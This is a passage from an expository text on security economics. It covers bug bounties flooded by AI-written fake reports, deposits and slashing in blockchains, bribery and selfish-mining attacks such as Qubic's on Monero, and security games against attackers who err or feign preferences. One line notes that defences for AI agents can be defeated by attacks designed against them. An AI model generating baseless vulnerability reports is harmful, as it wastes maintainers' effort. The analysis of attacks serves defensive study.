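| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.34 |

Elasticity is the percentage change in reported flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity above 1 means reports grew by a larger percentage than the average reward. The estimate for the most important systems was 7.24, but the plausible range was 2.2 to 32.4, so Google could not safely use the estimate to predict the effect of another increase.

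The higher rewards attracted a small group of newcomers who found many more flaws than earlier newcomers had, although the number of newcomers each month did not rise. Experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the new talent may have come from other companies' programmes. If so, part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies. The study can't show whether anyone reported a flaw they would otherwise have sold, because it counts only reports.

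### Reports written with AI

If a bounty is $500 and a baseless report has a 1% chance of fooling the reviewers, sending one is worth $5 on average. Few people would spend hours writing a convincing report by hand for that, but an AI model can write one for pennies, and the owner still has to pay someone to read it. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI.

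The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had paid bounties since April 2019. In 2025 they were overwhelmed by "slop", AI-written reports of imaginary flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting", according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

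Fewer reports arrived at first, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* thought it was too early to draw conclusions. The project had also moved its reports from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, to the code-sharing site GitHub. It soon regretted this and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* called their quality high even though AI had helped with most of them. One of that week's seven reports was a real vulnerability. Later in the year, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that about 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed and that he expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record.

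Better AI tools, rather than the end of payments, probably explain much of the change in curl's reports, since maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, noticed the same change. Curl's experience still shows that a well-known project can get plenty of useful reports without paying for them, though a less popular one might not.

AI has made flaws easier to find for both defenders and attackers, and now there are often too few people to fix them. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies set up in 2012 to reward people who find flaws in widely shared software, had paid out more than $1.5 million, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. It stopped taking new submissions in 2026. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them (quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses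 Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). The pause also stopped rewards at Node.js, a popular system for running web software, which had relied on the fund since 2016 (Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March.

If volunteers can fix ten flaws a month but receive twenty good reports, another bounty mostly makes the queue longer. Paying for repairs would do more good. The flaws remain when a project turns reports away, and criminals can find them with the same tools that reporters use.

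A small deposit would discourage baseless reports without shutting out good ones. Suppose anyone reporting a flaw must deposit 6, which is returned only if the flaw is real. A baseless report that succeeds 1% of the time now loses about 0.94 on average, while a researcher who is right half the time still expects to gain 247. Node.js has introduced a similar barrier that uses reputation instead of money. It requires a minimum "Signal", a score that HackerOne calculates from a person's earlier reports. Someone reporting their first flaw has no record, however good the report is.

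### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a participant who breaks the rules gains *G*, has put down a deposit *D*, and loses it with probability *f*. Cheating brings *G* − *f* × *D* on average, so the deposit deters it if

*G* ≤ *f* × *D*

If cheating earns 100,000 and the operator can prove half of all cases, the deposit must be at least 200,000 to deter it, or at least 500,000 if the operator can prove only one case in five. Unlike with a fine, the operator can collect a deposit without tracking down the cheater.

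Honest participants have to put down the deposit too. At 5% interest, a deposit of 200,000 costs each of them 10,000 a year, and a 1% annual risk of losing it by mistake adds an expected 2,000. They will stay out unless the operator pays them at least 12,000 a year.

Some blockchains use deposits on a large scale. A blockchain is a shared record of payments kept by many computers with no one in charge. Anyone can join under any number of false names, so the system can't settle disagreements by giving each name one vote. In a proof-of-work system such as Bitcoin, participants called miners compete to add the next "block" of payments, and their influence depends on their computing power. In a proof-of-stake system, participants are called validators, and their influence depends on how much of the system's own currency they have locked up as a deposit. The system can destroy the deposit of a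 validator who breaks the protocol, a punishment known as slashing. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022. Its founder had described a punitive version of proof of stake in *Slasher* (Buterin, 2014) more than eight years earlier.

These systems mainly have to prevent double-spending, in which an attacker pays for something, receives it, and then replaces the record with one in which the payment never happened.

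### The cost of security without forfeiture

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, argues that a blockchain without forfeiture is extremely expensive to secure. His argument has three steps:

1. Miners keep joining until their costs use up the reward, just as people kept joining the search for an easy flaw. If there are *N* units of computing power, each costing *c* per block, and the reward for a block is *R*, then *N* × *c* = *R*.
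2. An attacker with more power than all the honest miners together can rewrite the record. If the attack takes *A* times the honest miners' power for *t* blocks, it costs *A* × *t* × *N* × *c*. This has to exceed the value of a successful attack, *V*.
3. Replacing *N* × *c* with *R* gives *R* > *V*/(*A* × *t*).

In Budish's main example, the best attack on Bitcoin uses 1.43 times the honest miners' power for about 14 blocks, so *A* × *t* is about 20. The reward for every block must then be at least 5% of what an attacker could steal. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so preventing a theft of $1 billion would cost $2.6 trillion a year.

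Budish compares this with a bank that can't call the police. An ordinary bank needs few guards because it can rely on police and courts that also protect thousands of other banks. A blockchain without legal protection is like a bank that always needs enough guards to defeat the largest possible gang. If the possible theft becomes ten times larger, so does the cost of security.

An attack may cost even less than calculated, because an attacker who rewrites the record also collects the rewards for the new blocks. If the attacker had no other costs or losses, the attack would be free. But sellers can make attacks more expensive by waiting longer before handing over goods. If the attacker had to keep the attack going for about a week, preventing the $1 billion theft would cost $47.8 billion a year.

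These figures depend on how much thieves could steal, which nobody knows, and on the assumption that they would face no legal penalties. Budish presents them as a warning about what would happen if such systems became central to world finance, not as an estimate of what Bitcoin needs today.

Replacing computers with locked-up money doesn't solve the problem by itself. Gans and Gandal (2019), in *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain*, extended an earlier version of Budish's argument and found that proof of stake costs as much as proof of work, though the cost comes from tying up money. Security becomes cheaper only if attackers lose their capital as well as paying to use it for a few hours. With Budish's figures for Bitcoin, it becomes about 2,500 times cheaper, and preventing the $1 billion theft costs about $1 billion a year.

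Attackers could lose their capital if the attack destroyed confidence in the currency, but honest owners would lose theirs too, and a saboteur could profit by betting on the crash. Courts could also punish attackers, although Budish asked whether the system could work without courts. Slashing is attractive because it takes money only from attackers.

### When slashing works

Suppose there are 90 equal validators, and a block becomes final when 60 have signed it. If two contradictory blocks both become final, they carry at least 120 signatures between them, so at least 30 validators must have signed both. Their signatures prove their guilt, and the system can destroy their stakes.

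Proof of guilt is not enough, because the honest validators have to see it and agree on the punishment before the cheats withdraw their money. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, worked out when a system can guarantee this without harming honest participants. The answer depends on how reliable the validators and the network are:

| Conditions | Share an attacker needs to create contradictory records | Share at which an attacker can escape targeted punishment |
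|---|---|---|
| Honest validators may go offline; messages arrive within a known time | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Honest validators stay online; messages may take any length of time | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Honest validators stay online; messages arrive within a known time | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under the first two sets of conditions, any attacker strong enough to cheat can also escape punishment. In the proof for the first set, there are two equally powerful groups. One maintains the record honestly while the other secretly builds its own, as if it had never heard from the first, and publishes it later. A newcomer can't tell which group was really cut off and which was pretending, so any rule that punished the guilty group would punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed.

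The second proof divides the validators into three equal groups, two honest and one dishonest. The network fails between the honest groups, and the dishonest group helps each of them approve a different record. If the failure lasts long enough, the dishonest group can sell its stake before the honest groups compare records.

Under the third set of conditions, Budish and colleagues designed a system that punishes any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. It uses three rounds of voting on each block instead of the usual two, so that proof of guilt spreads in time. Validators also have to wait to withdraw their money, and the wait is longer than honest validators could need to contact one another in an emergency. Ethereum has a similar waiting period and also fines validators who go offline, which helps ensure that they stay online, as the system assumes.

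In the deposit condition, *f* is close to 1 for an attacker with between one-third and two-thirds of the stake, and the attacker stands to lose at least a third of all the stake. If validators have locked up $90 billion, such an attack has to bring in more than $30 billion to be worthwhile. Attackers with more than two-thirds of the stake control the vote on their own punishment, so *f* may be zero, in which case a larger deposit doesn't help.

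Slashing is also much weaker against attackers who refuse to sign anything. Attackers with more than a third of the stake can stop the system this way, and nobody can prove that their silence isn't due to a broken connection. Ethereum therefore takes money from silent validators only slowly. Budish calculates that stopping it for a day would cost an attacker only 0.09% of the honest validators' total stake, and stopping it for a week 4.68%. Requiring 90% of validators to sign each block would let the system punish even attackers who hold almost 90% of the stake, but anyone with just over 10% could then stop it, and a one-day stoppage would cost only 0.02%.

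### Bribes that cost nothing if they succeed

Attackers can offer incentives too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller. It targets systems in which users vote on a fact, such as a price, and everyone in the majority gets a reward. Suppose the reward is 10. If people expect others to tell the truth, they should tell it too. The attacker promises to pay 11 to anyone who votes for a false answer, but only if that answer loses.

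| | You vote for the truth | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The truth wins | 10 | 11 |
| The false answer wins | 0 | 10 |

Voting for the false answer is now better whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins and the attacker pays nothing. To make the promise believable, the attacker needs enough money to cover a failure. With 100 voters, the attacker could owe at most 49 × 11 = 539, but can lock this money in a contract that executes automatically and take it back after winning.

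The same bribe works against proof of work. When Buterin wrote, miners earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the winning version of the record and nothing for one on the losing version. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to any miner whose block was on the attacker's version if that version lost.

Large deposits make the promise harder to fund. If everyone in the minority also loses a deposit of 1,000, the bribe has to exceed 1,010, and the attacker needs almost 50,000 in reserve instead of 539. If the bribe succeeds, the attacker still pays nothing, and truthful voters lose their deposits. Slashing avoids penalizing truthful voters when it relies on proof, such as two contradictory signatures, instead of on which side won.

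Buterin also considered asking voters to choose the false answer just under half the time, so that the truth would win and the group would collect many of the bribes. But each voter would do better by always voting for the false answer, so the agreement would collapse. He thought Bitcoin might have survived partly because some miners are altruistic enough to make attackers doubt they would win.

Deposits also help against ordinary bribes. A validator who accepts a small bribe to help with an attack may lose money when the currency falls afterwards, but refusing would hardly have prevented the fall. Budish and colleagues cite work by Deb and others showing that small bribes can therefore succeed, whereas a validator who expects to lose their own stake will demand a large one.

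An attacker can also drive honest validators away instead of buying them. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) describes how an attacker can accept some losses to reduce other validators' income until they leave. The attacker then has a larger share of the remaining deposits, which increases their earnings and makes a takeover easier.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic tried something similar by paying people to mine Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency that uses proof of work. Qubic sold the Monero they mined and used the money to pay them bonuses and buy back its own tokens. Monero's miners mostly use ordinary processors and put down no deposit, so they risked little of their own money by joining the campaign.

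Qubic announced that it had achieved a "51% takeover" of Monero. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) combined blocks from Monero's network with records that volunteers had collected from Qubic's, and checked them against keys that Qubic later published. Qubic had mined 23.38% of blocks on average. Its share approached or exceeded half in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a whole day.

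Qubic also tried selfish mining, in which a miner keeps new blocks secret and builds on them while everyone else wastes work on the older record. When the miner publishes the hidden blocks, they can replace those of honest miners. Under the standard formula, this is profitable only with more than a third of the computing power if other miners side with the honest block in a tie, as Monero's nearly always did. Qubic averaged 28.33% of the computing power in the periods when it seems to have been withholding blocks. For that share, the formula predicts 24.56% of the accepted blocks, and Qubic got 25.75%.

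Withholding blocks also made Monero temporarily easier to mine, which offset some of the loss. Over all the attacks and the gaps that followed, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than expected from honest mining.

The campaign did disrupt Monero. It caused more blocks to be wasted and made the network replace several recent blocks at once more often, which gives sellers a reason to wait longer before trusting a payment. Qubic may also have valued the publicity. Prices give no evidence of lasting damage to confidence in Monero, if that was a goal. Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero's price fell by 1.0% and the price of Qubic's token fell by 43.2%, although many other things affect both prices.

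Because Qubic recruited strangers, it had to send them instructions over an open network. Monero's supporters used these instructions to reconstruct Qubic's hidden blocks and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages, and when observers broke the encryption, it changed the method and began leaving some transactions out of the instructions. Observers could then rebuild the blocks only after Qubic had released them. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early publication had reduced Qubic's earnings.

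Monero's developers have discussed two other defences. The first is for miners to give less weight to blocks that arrive suspiciously late. This would make hidden blocks less valuable, but it would work only if honest blocks arrive quickly. The second, "detective mining", is for other miners to use the attacker's instructions to find the hidden blocks and build on them. This fails if the attacker leaves out transactions, and it requires honest miners to extend the attacker's version of the record.

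Buterin has suggested adding deposits to proof of work, with penalties for miners who support two versions of the record at once. Such penalties would probably not have stopped Qubic's main tactic, because a block held back deliberately can look the same as one delayed by a slow connection.

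## Attackers who learn, mislead or miscalculate

The best odds in the guard's game depend on the attacker responding exactly as predicted. With the guard at A on 60% of days, the attacker is indifferent between A and B, and the defender's loss is 2.4 only if the attacker picks B. If the attacker chooses at random, the loss rises to 3.2, above the 2.86 of simultaneous play.

Guarding A on 61% of days breaks the tie, but this helps only if the attacker notices that B is now worth 0.15 more. A real attacker may miss such a small difference or learn the odds slowly from experience. An attacker who knows the defender is watching may also choose targets to mislead the defender.

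### Attackers who make mistakes

The standard model of mistakes is quantal response, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. The attacker chooses better targets more often but not always, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If *U* is the expected payoff from attacking a target, the probability of an attack there is proportional to

exp(*λ* × *U*)

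The number *λ* measures how closely the attacker follows the payoffs. When *λ* is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows, the attacker's choices get closer to a best response.

Suppose *λ* is 1 and an attack is certain. At 61% coverage of A, the attacker still strikes A 46% of the time, and the defender loses 3.12. If the defender moves coverage to 70% at A and 30% at B, an attack on A is worth 1 to the attacker and an attack on B is worth 2.5. The attacker then strikes A with probability exp(1)/(exp(1) + exp(2.5)), which is about 18%. The defender's loss falls to 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 2.8, or about 2.84.

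| Attacker's *λ* | Loss with 60% at A | Loss with 70% at A | Best time at A | Loss at the best odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 3.20 | 2.90 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 2.86 | 72% | 2.86 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 2.84 | 69% | 2.83 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 64% | 2.61 |
| Perfect best response | 2.40 | 2.80 | 60% | 2.40 |

The defender does worst against a moderately confused attacker. The defender can ignore B against a random attacker and steer a perfect attacker towards B, but neither strategy works well against an attacker in between.

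The loss with 70% at A hardly changes with *λ* because 70% is close to five-sevenths (about 71%). At five-sevenths, the defender loses 2.86 whichever target the attacker chooses. This is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the smallest worst-case loss. In such a small game, a defender who models the attacker's mistakes does barely better than one who plays maximin without modeling the attacker.

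Exact ties are common in computer networks, which often contain several identical machines. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies where to place decoys in a simulated network of 16 machines with real software flaws. The standard plan left five machines equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's calculated loss was 76.9, but it rose to about 77.4 when attackers split evenly among the five. With an older system for scoring the same flaws, nine machines were equally attractive but differed much more in value, and the loss rose from a calculated 63 to about 80.

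Rahman and colleagues tried 144 combinations of assumed and actual *λ*, and plans designed for quantal response did better in all of them. In the first network, though, the margin was 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1%. They also report gains of 46% to 175% from another set of tests, which are hard to reconcile with such small margins.

### What players did in the laboratory

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested these ideas with an online game modelled on Los Angeles airport. Players chose one of eight gates to open, knowing that three guards stood behind the eight gates. For each gate, the screen showed the probability of a guard, the points won if the gate was unguarded and the points lost if it was guarded. Each point was worth a cent.

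The experiment used seven sets of payoffs and ten ways of placing the guards, and between 80 and 91 people played each combination. The three defences based on quantal response beat maximin in all seven sets of payoffs. They also beat the defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker in six sets, and the seventh had no clear winner. Maximin did much worse here than in the guard's game, probably because it protected gates that players seldom chose.

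Some other defences failed because they assumed that no attacker would make a bad choice. At one gate, a player could win 1 or lose 10, so two of the defences guarded it no more than 5% of the time. About a tenth of players opened it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time one succeeded.

A rival method called MATCH limits the harm from an attacker's mistakes without trying to predict them. It ensures that the defender never loses more from a mistake than a chosen multiple of what the attacker loses. MATCH had beaten quantal response in an earlier experiment with more than 100 sets of payoffs, which raised the question of whether modelling human behaviour was worth the effort.

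In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) responded with a better model of what influences players, replacing the expected payoff with a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty. They estimated the weights from the choices of 33 players, and the results suggest that people react strongly to coverage. Raising coverage by ten percentage points deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The model's predictions fitted players' choices in 51% of the payoff sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

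547 people played 11,102 games. The new defence did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse in one. Much of that advantage came from its better description of players' preferences. Against a version of MATCH with the same description and a carefully chosen limit, it did better in only five sets and worse in three.

Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the online players, with a *λ* of 0.91 compared with 0.77. But the new defence still beat the one designed for perfect rationality in all 22 sets, 19 times by a significant margin. Expertise alone doesn't seem to produce the perfectly rational attacker that the theory assumes. An attacker with months to prepare and much more at stake than a few cents might come closer.

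### Predicting where poachers will strike

Poaching is a better test of such models than terrorism because it happens often and leaves evidence. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses past patrol records to predict where poachers will set traps, and plans routes for rangers. Its predictions are based on terrain, roads, villages, animal numbers and recent patrols, which may have scared poachers away. Rangers miss many well-hidden snares, so PAWS treats finding none as stronger evidence of safety in areas where rangers have searched more.

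In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested the predictions in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and sorted them into high, medium and low predicted risk. The rangers didn't know which area was in which group. The table shows how many square-kilometre cells the rangers patrolled and in how many of those they found signs of poaching.

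| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The Cambodian results are more convincing than the Ugandan ones. In Uganda, rangers walked much further in the high-risk cells, and rangers who walk further find more snares. In the first Ugandan trial, they found about 8 affected cells per 100 kilometres in the high-risk group and 16 in the low-risk group, so the extra walking could explain the whole difference. In the first Cambodian trial, effort was similar in all three groups and the difference was still large.

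During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than a thousand snares, compared with two or three hundred in a normal month. This is weaker evidence for PAWS, because the sanctuary had more than doubled its number of rangers since 2016 and the trial sent them to places they had seldom searched. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that in the system's first trial, in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of earlier months. Xu and colleagues make a similar objection to that trial, which had no control group.

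These trials tested whether PAWS could identify where poachers were active. They didn't test whether patrols planned with it reduce poaching, which would require comparing similar areas with and without such patrols over a long period. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) presents a newer prediction model and describes planned trials in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park. Rangers are to spread their effort evenly across the risk groups, which would remove the main weakness of the Ugandan results.

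### Learning the best odds from the attacks

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try different odds and see how the attacks respond. In the guard's game, the defender needs only the point at which the attacker switches from A to B, and can find it without knowing that an unguarded A is worth 8. With the guard at A 50% of the time, the attacker strikes A. At 75% and then 62.5%, the attacker strikes B, and at 56.25% the attacker strikes A again. Each trial halves the range that could contain the switch, so ten trials locate it to within a tenth of a percentage point.

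Many targets make the search harder, because the attacker can switch between any pair of them. According to *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024), a method that Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia published in 2014 finds nearly the best odds in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of targets.

The bigger practical problem is that the defender needs enough attacks to learn from. The attacker has to know the odds in each trial, so one trial may take months. The attacker's mistakes slow the learning further. With the guard at A 62% of the time, an attacker with a *λ* of 1 chooses B in about 57% of attacks, and the defender would need nearly 200 attacks to distinguish that from a coin toss. An airport cannot supply that much data, though a park with hundreds of snares a month may.

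The attackers may also change from one day to the next. A 2015 method by Balcan, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia works for attackers who arrive in any order, as long as their payoffs come from a known list. It is designed to keep regret low, which *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines as the gap between what a player earned and what the best single choice would have earned over the same period. A no-regret method makes the average gap per round shrink towards zero.

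### When the attacker learns too

Attackers can also use no-regret methods. Suppose the guard stands at A on 70 days out of 100. An attacker who struck A every day would have earned 100, while striking B every day would have earned 250, so the attacker's regret is 150. A no-regret attacker would notice the growing gap and move to B without seeing the guard's odds.

A defender who has no believable way to announce a strategy can still teach such an attacker to prefer B by guarding A on 61% of days for long enough. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, a player can always do at least as well against a no-regret learner as in the Stackelberg equilibrium.

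The defender might hope to do even better by exploiting the attacker's slowness. Suppose the attacker always strikes the target with the best record so far:

1. The guard stands at A for 30 days. The attacker strikes B, and the defender loses 4 a day, or 120 in total. An attack on A every day would have earned −60, and an attack on B has earned 120.
2. The guard moves to B for 20 days. The attacker keeps going there because of its good record, and the guard is waiting each time.
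3. After those 20 days, both targets have a record of 100 and the trick stops working.

The defender has lost 120 over 50 days, or 2.4 a day, with the guard at A 60% of the time. This equals the Stackelberg result, which Deng and colleagues proved a player can never beat when the learner has only two actions. The attacker in the guard's game can also stay at home, but this never has the best record because one of the targets always averages at least 2.

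With more than two actions, the defender can do strictly better than the Stackelberg result against "mean-based" learners, which nearly always choose one of the actions with the best average record. Attackers can protect themselves by using a stricter rule called no-swap-regret, which checks, for each action, whether another would have done better on the occasions when the attacker used that action. Against such an attacker, the Stackelberg result is again the most the defender can get.

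*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best way to exploit a mean-based learner is computationally hard in general. A human attacker might also spot a pattern as regular as 30 days followed by 20. In the guard's game, randomizing each day with fixed odds gives the defender the same 2.4 without creating a pattern.

### Wrong models that fit the evidence

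Learning doesn't always correct a mistake. Suppose the defender wrongly believes that the game is zero-sum, with an unguarded A worth 10 to the attacker, an unguarded B worth 4, and no penalty for being caught. Under that belief, the defender's best choice is the maximin strategy, which guards A 71% of the time. The real attacker responds by striking B every time. The attacker the defender imagines would be indifferent between the two targets, so the attacks on B never contradict the defender's belief. The defender therefore has no reason to change strategy and keeps losing 2.86 instead of 2.4.

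*Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies players who may both have the wrong model. Its example is NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, so many organisations responded as they would to criminals who wanted money. NotPetya's purpose was actually destruction, and the mistake delayed effective action.

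Hammar and colleagues study a game in which the attacker decides when to try to take over another server, and the defender decides when to restore the servers, which interrupts service for customers. The defender sees only security alerts, while the attacker sees everything. In their method, conjectural online learning, each player has a conjecture, which is a set of possible models with a probability for each. The set may not include the true model. After every observation, the players update these probabilities and plan a few steps ahead using the models they now consider likely.

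They proved that the conjectures settle on the models that best fit what each player observes. The game can then reach an equilibrium in which both players respond optimally to beliefs that may be wrong, much like the defender with the imaginary attacker. If no model on the list is close to the truth, even the best fit may be poor.

Hammar and colleagues tested the method on a replica of a company network with 64 virtual servers and ten kinds of attack. The method adapted to changes in network traffic and did better than the intrusion detection system Snort on several measures, including the share of attacks blocked. Software carried out these attacks, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work against a human intruder who deliberately misleads the defender.

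### Attackers who pretend

A defender who learns from attacks gives the attacker a reason to choose misleading ones. Suppose the attacker in the guard's game knows that the defender is looking for the switch point, and acts as if that point were 71% instead of 60%. When the guard is at A 65% of the time, the attacker strikes A, even though an attack on A is worth only 1.5 and an attack on B is worth 2.25. The defender concludes that the guard needs to be at A 71% of the time. From then on, the attacker strikes B and gains 2.57 per attack instead of 2, while the defender loses 2.86 instead of 2.4.

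A bigger lie would backfire. If the attacker seemed to switch away from A only when it was guarded 80% of the time, the defender would do better to guard it slightly less than that and accept the attacks there, losing only about 2 on average. The attacker would then have to keep attacking A for almost no gain to maintain the pretence.

The attacker's best lie therefore leads the defender to the maximin odds. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that this holds for security games in general. The attacker can usually bring about this result by behaving as if the game were zero-sum. Learning is then pointless, because the defender could have calculated the maximin odds without knowing anything about the attacker.

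In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to all Stackelberg games. A follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least the maximin payoff, by responding badly to everything else the leader tries. The follower can also calculate the best lie quickly and make it consistent with a single set of false payoffs, so the leader has no contradiction to detect.

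### Making it unprofitable to pretend

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) use two wildlife areas to show how a defender can respond. Rangers can patrol one area at a time. They gain 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and lose 1 if the poacher gets away. A caught poacher loses 1. Black-market prices change during the year, and only the poacher knows them. Half the time prices are even, and a successful trip is worth 1 in either area. Otherwise they are uneven, and a successful trip is worth 3 in area 1 and a third in area 2.

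If the rangers knew the prices, they would patrol area 1 half the time when prices were even and three-quarters of the time when they were uneven. In both cases the poacher would gain nothing on average and would go to area 1. The rangers' average payoff would then be 0 with even prices and 0.5 with uneven ones.

But when prices are uneven, the poacher can act as if they were even. The rangers then patrol each area half the time, so a trip to area 1 is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 to the poacher, and the rangers get nothing.

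The rangers can prevent this with a very small change. Whenever the poacher behaves as if prices are even, the rangers patrol area 1 slightly more than half the time. A poacher who really faces even prices now prefers area 2, so one who is pretending must go there too or reveal the pretence. When prices are uneven, a trip to area 2 loses the poacher a third of a point on average, so the poacher no longer gains by pretending.

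| Rangers' approach | Average when prices are even | Average when prices are uneven | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the prices | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Trust the poacher's behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make pretending unprofitable | −0.005 | 0.5 | 0.2475 |

The rangers commit to a policy, a rule that fixes the patrol odds for each kind of poacher they might think they face. With it, they give up 0.005 against an honest poacher and recover 99% of what they would have earned with full knowledge. The poacher has to know and believe the rule, just as the attacker in the guard's game has to believe the published odds.

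The defender's best policy is hard to compute in Stackelberg games generally. For security games, *Manipulating a Learning Defender* gives a method that finds it quickly, as long as the defender can list the possible types of attacker. Under this policy, each type does best by behaving honestly. In Gan and colleagues' simulations, ignoring deception did the defender little harm when all the listed attackers had random payoffs. It did much more harm when the list also included a zero-sum attacker, because the other types could imitate that attacker. The best policy sometimes recovered almost everything the defender would have earned from honest attackers.

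If the defender can't list the possibilities, Gan and colleagues suggest imitating quantal response. When the attacker seems indifferent between several targets, the defender chooses one partly at random and shifts the odds slightly to make that target the most attractive. An honest attacker doesn't mind, because the targets are equally good. In the guard's game, an attacker who pretends that the game is zero-sum would have to strike A half the time and would gain only 1.71 on average, compared with 2 for behaving honestly. A smaller lie might still benefit the attacker, so this method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

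A defender can also benefit from being more patient than the attacker, and *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes a method for a defender who cares more about the distant future. An attacker who lies loses something now and gains only once the defender has acted on the lie. Suppose the attacker loses 1 today and gains 3 after ten rounds. An attacker who values each round 20% less than the one before it would value that gain at only about 0.32 today, and so would behave honestly.

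### What it costs to prepare for many kinds of attacker

A defender can also choose fixed odds that work reasonably well against a range of attackers. Gan and colleagues note that such designs are immune to lies, because they don't use information from the attacker, but that the resulting defence is weaker. The guard's game shows how much weaker it is. For MATCH, the table uses a limit of 1, so an attacker's mistake can't reduce the defender's payoff by more than it reduces the attacker's.

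| Design | Guard's time at A | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss if *λ* is 1 | Largest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a perfect attacker | 60% | 2.40 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| MATCH | 65.5% | 2.62 | 2.87 | 3.45 |
| For quantal response with *λ* = 1 | 69% | 2.76 | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| Maximin | 71.4% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Full protection against surprises leaves the defender 0.46 worse off against a perfect attacker who settles ties in the defender's favour, and up to 1.14 better off against an unfriendly one. Maximin is a sensible choice here for a defender who knows little about the attacker. The laboratory results suggest that the loss can be much larger in a game with many targets, because maximin guards against attacks that almost nobody would make.

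The loss from planning for a range of *λ* can also be very small. In Rahman and colleagues' network, plans that allowed for values from 0.5 to 50 came within about a tenth of a point of a plan designed for a single value. A plan designed for quantal response also performed well against several attackers who made other kinds of mistakes. It did worse than the standard plan mainly against attackers who chose the exact best target most or all of the time, and by only 0.12 to 0.24 points.

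A defence's good record against familiar attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. Defences for AI systems can look strong until someone designs an attack specifically to defeat them. Wang, Chen and Gong showed this in 2026 for existing methods of combining AI agents' answers.

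## Where attacks go when protection changes: field evidence

A thief who finds one car too hard to steal may give up, take another car or find another way in. Criminologists call it displacement when attacks move to other targets, places or methods. The defender in the guard's game can calculate where the attacker will go, but in real life someone has to count the attacks, and those that moved are usually recorded by someone other than the defender.

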